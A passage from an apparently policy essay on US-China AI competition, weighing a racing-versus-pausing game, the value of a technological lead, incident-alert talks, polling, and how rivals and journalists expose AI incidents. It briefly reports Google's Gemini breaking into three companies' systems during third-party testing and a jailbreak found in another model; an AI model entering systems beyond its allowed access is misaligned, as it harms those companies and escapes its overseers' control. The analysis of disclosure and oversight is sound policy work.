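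A state that dismisses a warning shot is easier to believe than one that promises to pause. In this game, no state gains from convincing its rival that it will race, so a leader who says so is probably speaking to voters and investors at home, and the rival can take the words at face value. A promise to pause is believable only if the state also does something a racing state would not do, such as letting its rival verify the pause.

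The game leaves out a great deal:

- The payoffs are arbitrary. If a lead is worth 30, because a state fears that its rival would use it to dominate the world, racing is always better up to p = 0.3.
- The two states are identical, agree on p and choose only once. In reality they could pause for a month, watch each other and start again if the other cheats.
- One racing state is as dangerous as two. If two are more dangerous by more than 10 percentage points, pausing is better even when the other races.
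- Neither state can make racing safer or slow down by half.
- Companies don't appear, although they do most of the racing and often lobby the government that is supposed to choose.

The value of a lead is probably the most disputed of these. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that states greatly overrate it. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the "Regulation Sacrifice", and traces it in both governments and companies. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by lowering safety standards soon disappears. He also argues that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.

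If Abiri is right and a lead is worth 5 instead of 10, a state at p = 0.2 needs only a 25% chance that its rival will pause. But a small gap in test scores can hide a large gap in what models can do. A lead of a few months may also be worth far more if AI starts improving itself quickly, as Dario Amodei and China's regulator suspect it might. The countries' leaders are unlikely to accept Abiri's estimate while they tell voters that the race decides everything.

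The incentive to race fits the last column of the comparison table better than the other two explanations do. Rivals agreed to measures that did not restrict the race, such as the September incident channel. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left chip export controls out of the proposal when he raised the alerts with Chinese officials. Sending an alert does not make either side lose its lead, so they could agree on the channel without trusting each other to pause.

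The explanation doesn't account for some details. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's confidence in an American lead gave him more room to approve talks with China, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither state starts ahead in the game, so the game can't represent a leader who relaxes because he thinks he is winning. Chan still considered an AI arms control treaty very unlikely.

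Voters may also care less about the race than leaders assume. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider that competition important, but most people in both parties wanted AI kept under control.

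### How rivalry brings incidents to light

Rivalry can also help people learn about a danger. In most cases in the comparison table, someone other than the owner revealed the incident. Without the Swedish detectors, the journalists' questions and Hugging Face's announcement, the owners would probably have said much less.

Competition can also prompt an AI system's owner to investigate itself. Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach. A company with no competitors might have kept its own accident private, and there would have been no second case to compare it with.

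Journalists and victims, who aren't rivals, largely deserve the credit for revealing these incidents. Direct rivals revealed only a few of them. The American government made the case against Sverdlovsk, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable 5, and an American firm tested Kimi K3. But rivalry gives journalists and victims an audience. An article about a breach at Google is more useful to readers who are choosing between Google and OpenAI, and a congressional committee is more likely to pursue the breach when the opposing party can complain of inaction.

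Some theory supports the hopeful view. Wolitzky shows that, under certain conditions, a decision-maker can get the whole truth from two biased advisers. The decision-maker needs a step that both advisers dislike, and takes it whenever their reports disagree. Each adviser then has a reason to be honest as long as it expects the other to be. In late July 2026, both Google and its testing firm, Irregular, knew that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. A regulator could have questioned them separately and suspended Google's tests if their answers differed.

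This works only if both advisers know the truth and don't agree on a story beforehand. Irregular knew about the break-ins because it ran the tests, but a competitor such as OpenAI had no access to Google's records. Irregular also had good commercial reasons to keep its customer's secret. The theory guarantees only that honest reports are possible, since two advisers who expect each other to lie may both keep lying.

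People also discount an accusation when it comes from a rival, as described earlier. The United States was right about the source of the anthrax at Sverdlovsk, but the matter wasn't settled until there was a map that anyone could check. Rivals are good at finding incidents and making them hard to ignore, but they usually need someone more neutral to confirm what they found.

This kind of scrutiny is also harder in China than in the United States. American reporters exposed two American companies, but a Chinese reporter who learned of a breach at a Chinese developer would find it much harder to publish. China's open-weight models partly make up for this, since foreigners can test them without permission. The Chinese government would have to rely on American journalists, investigators and companies for most of its information about incidents inside American laboratories, and American officials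 have far fewer such sources in China.
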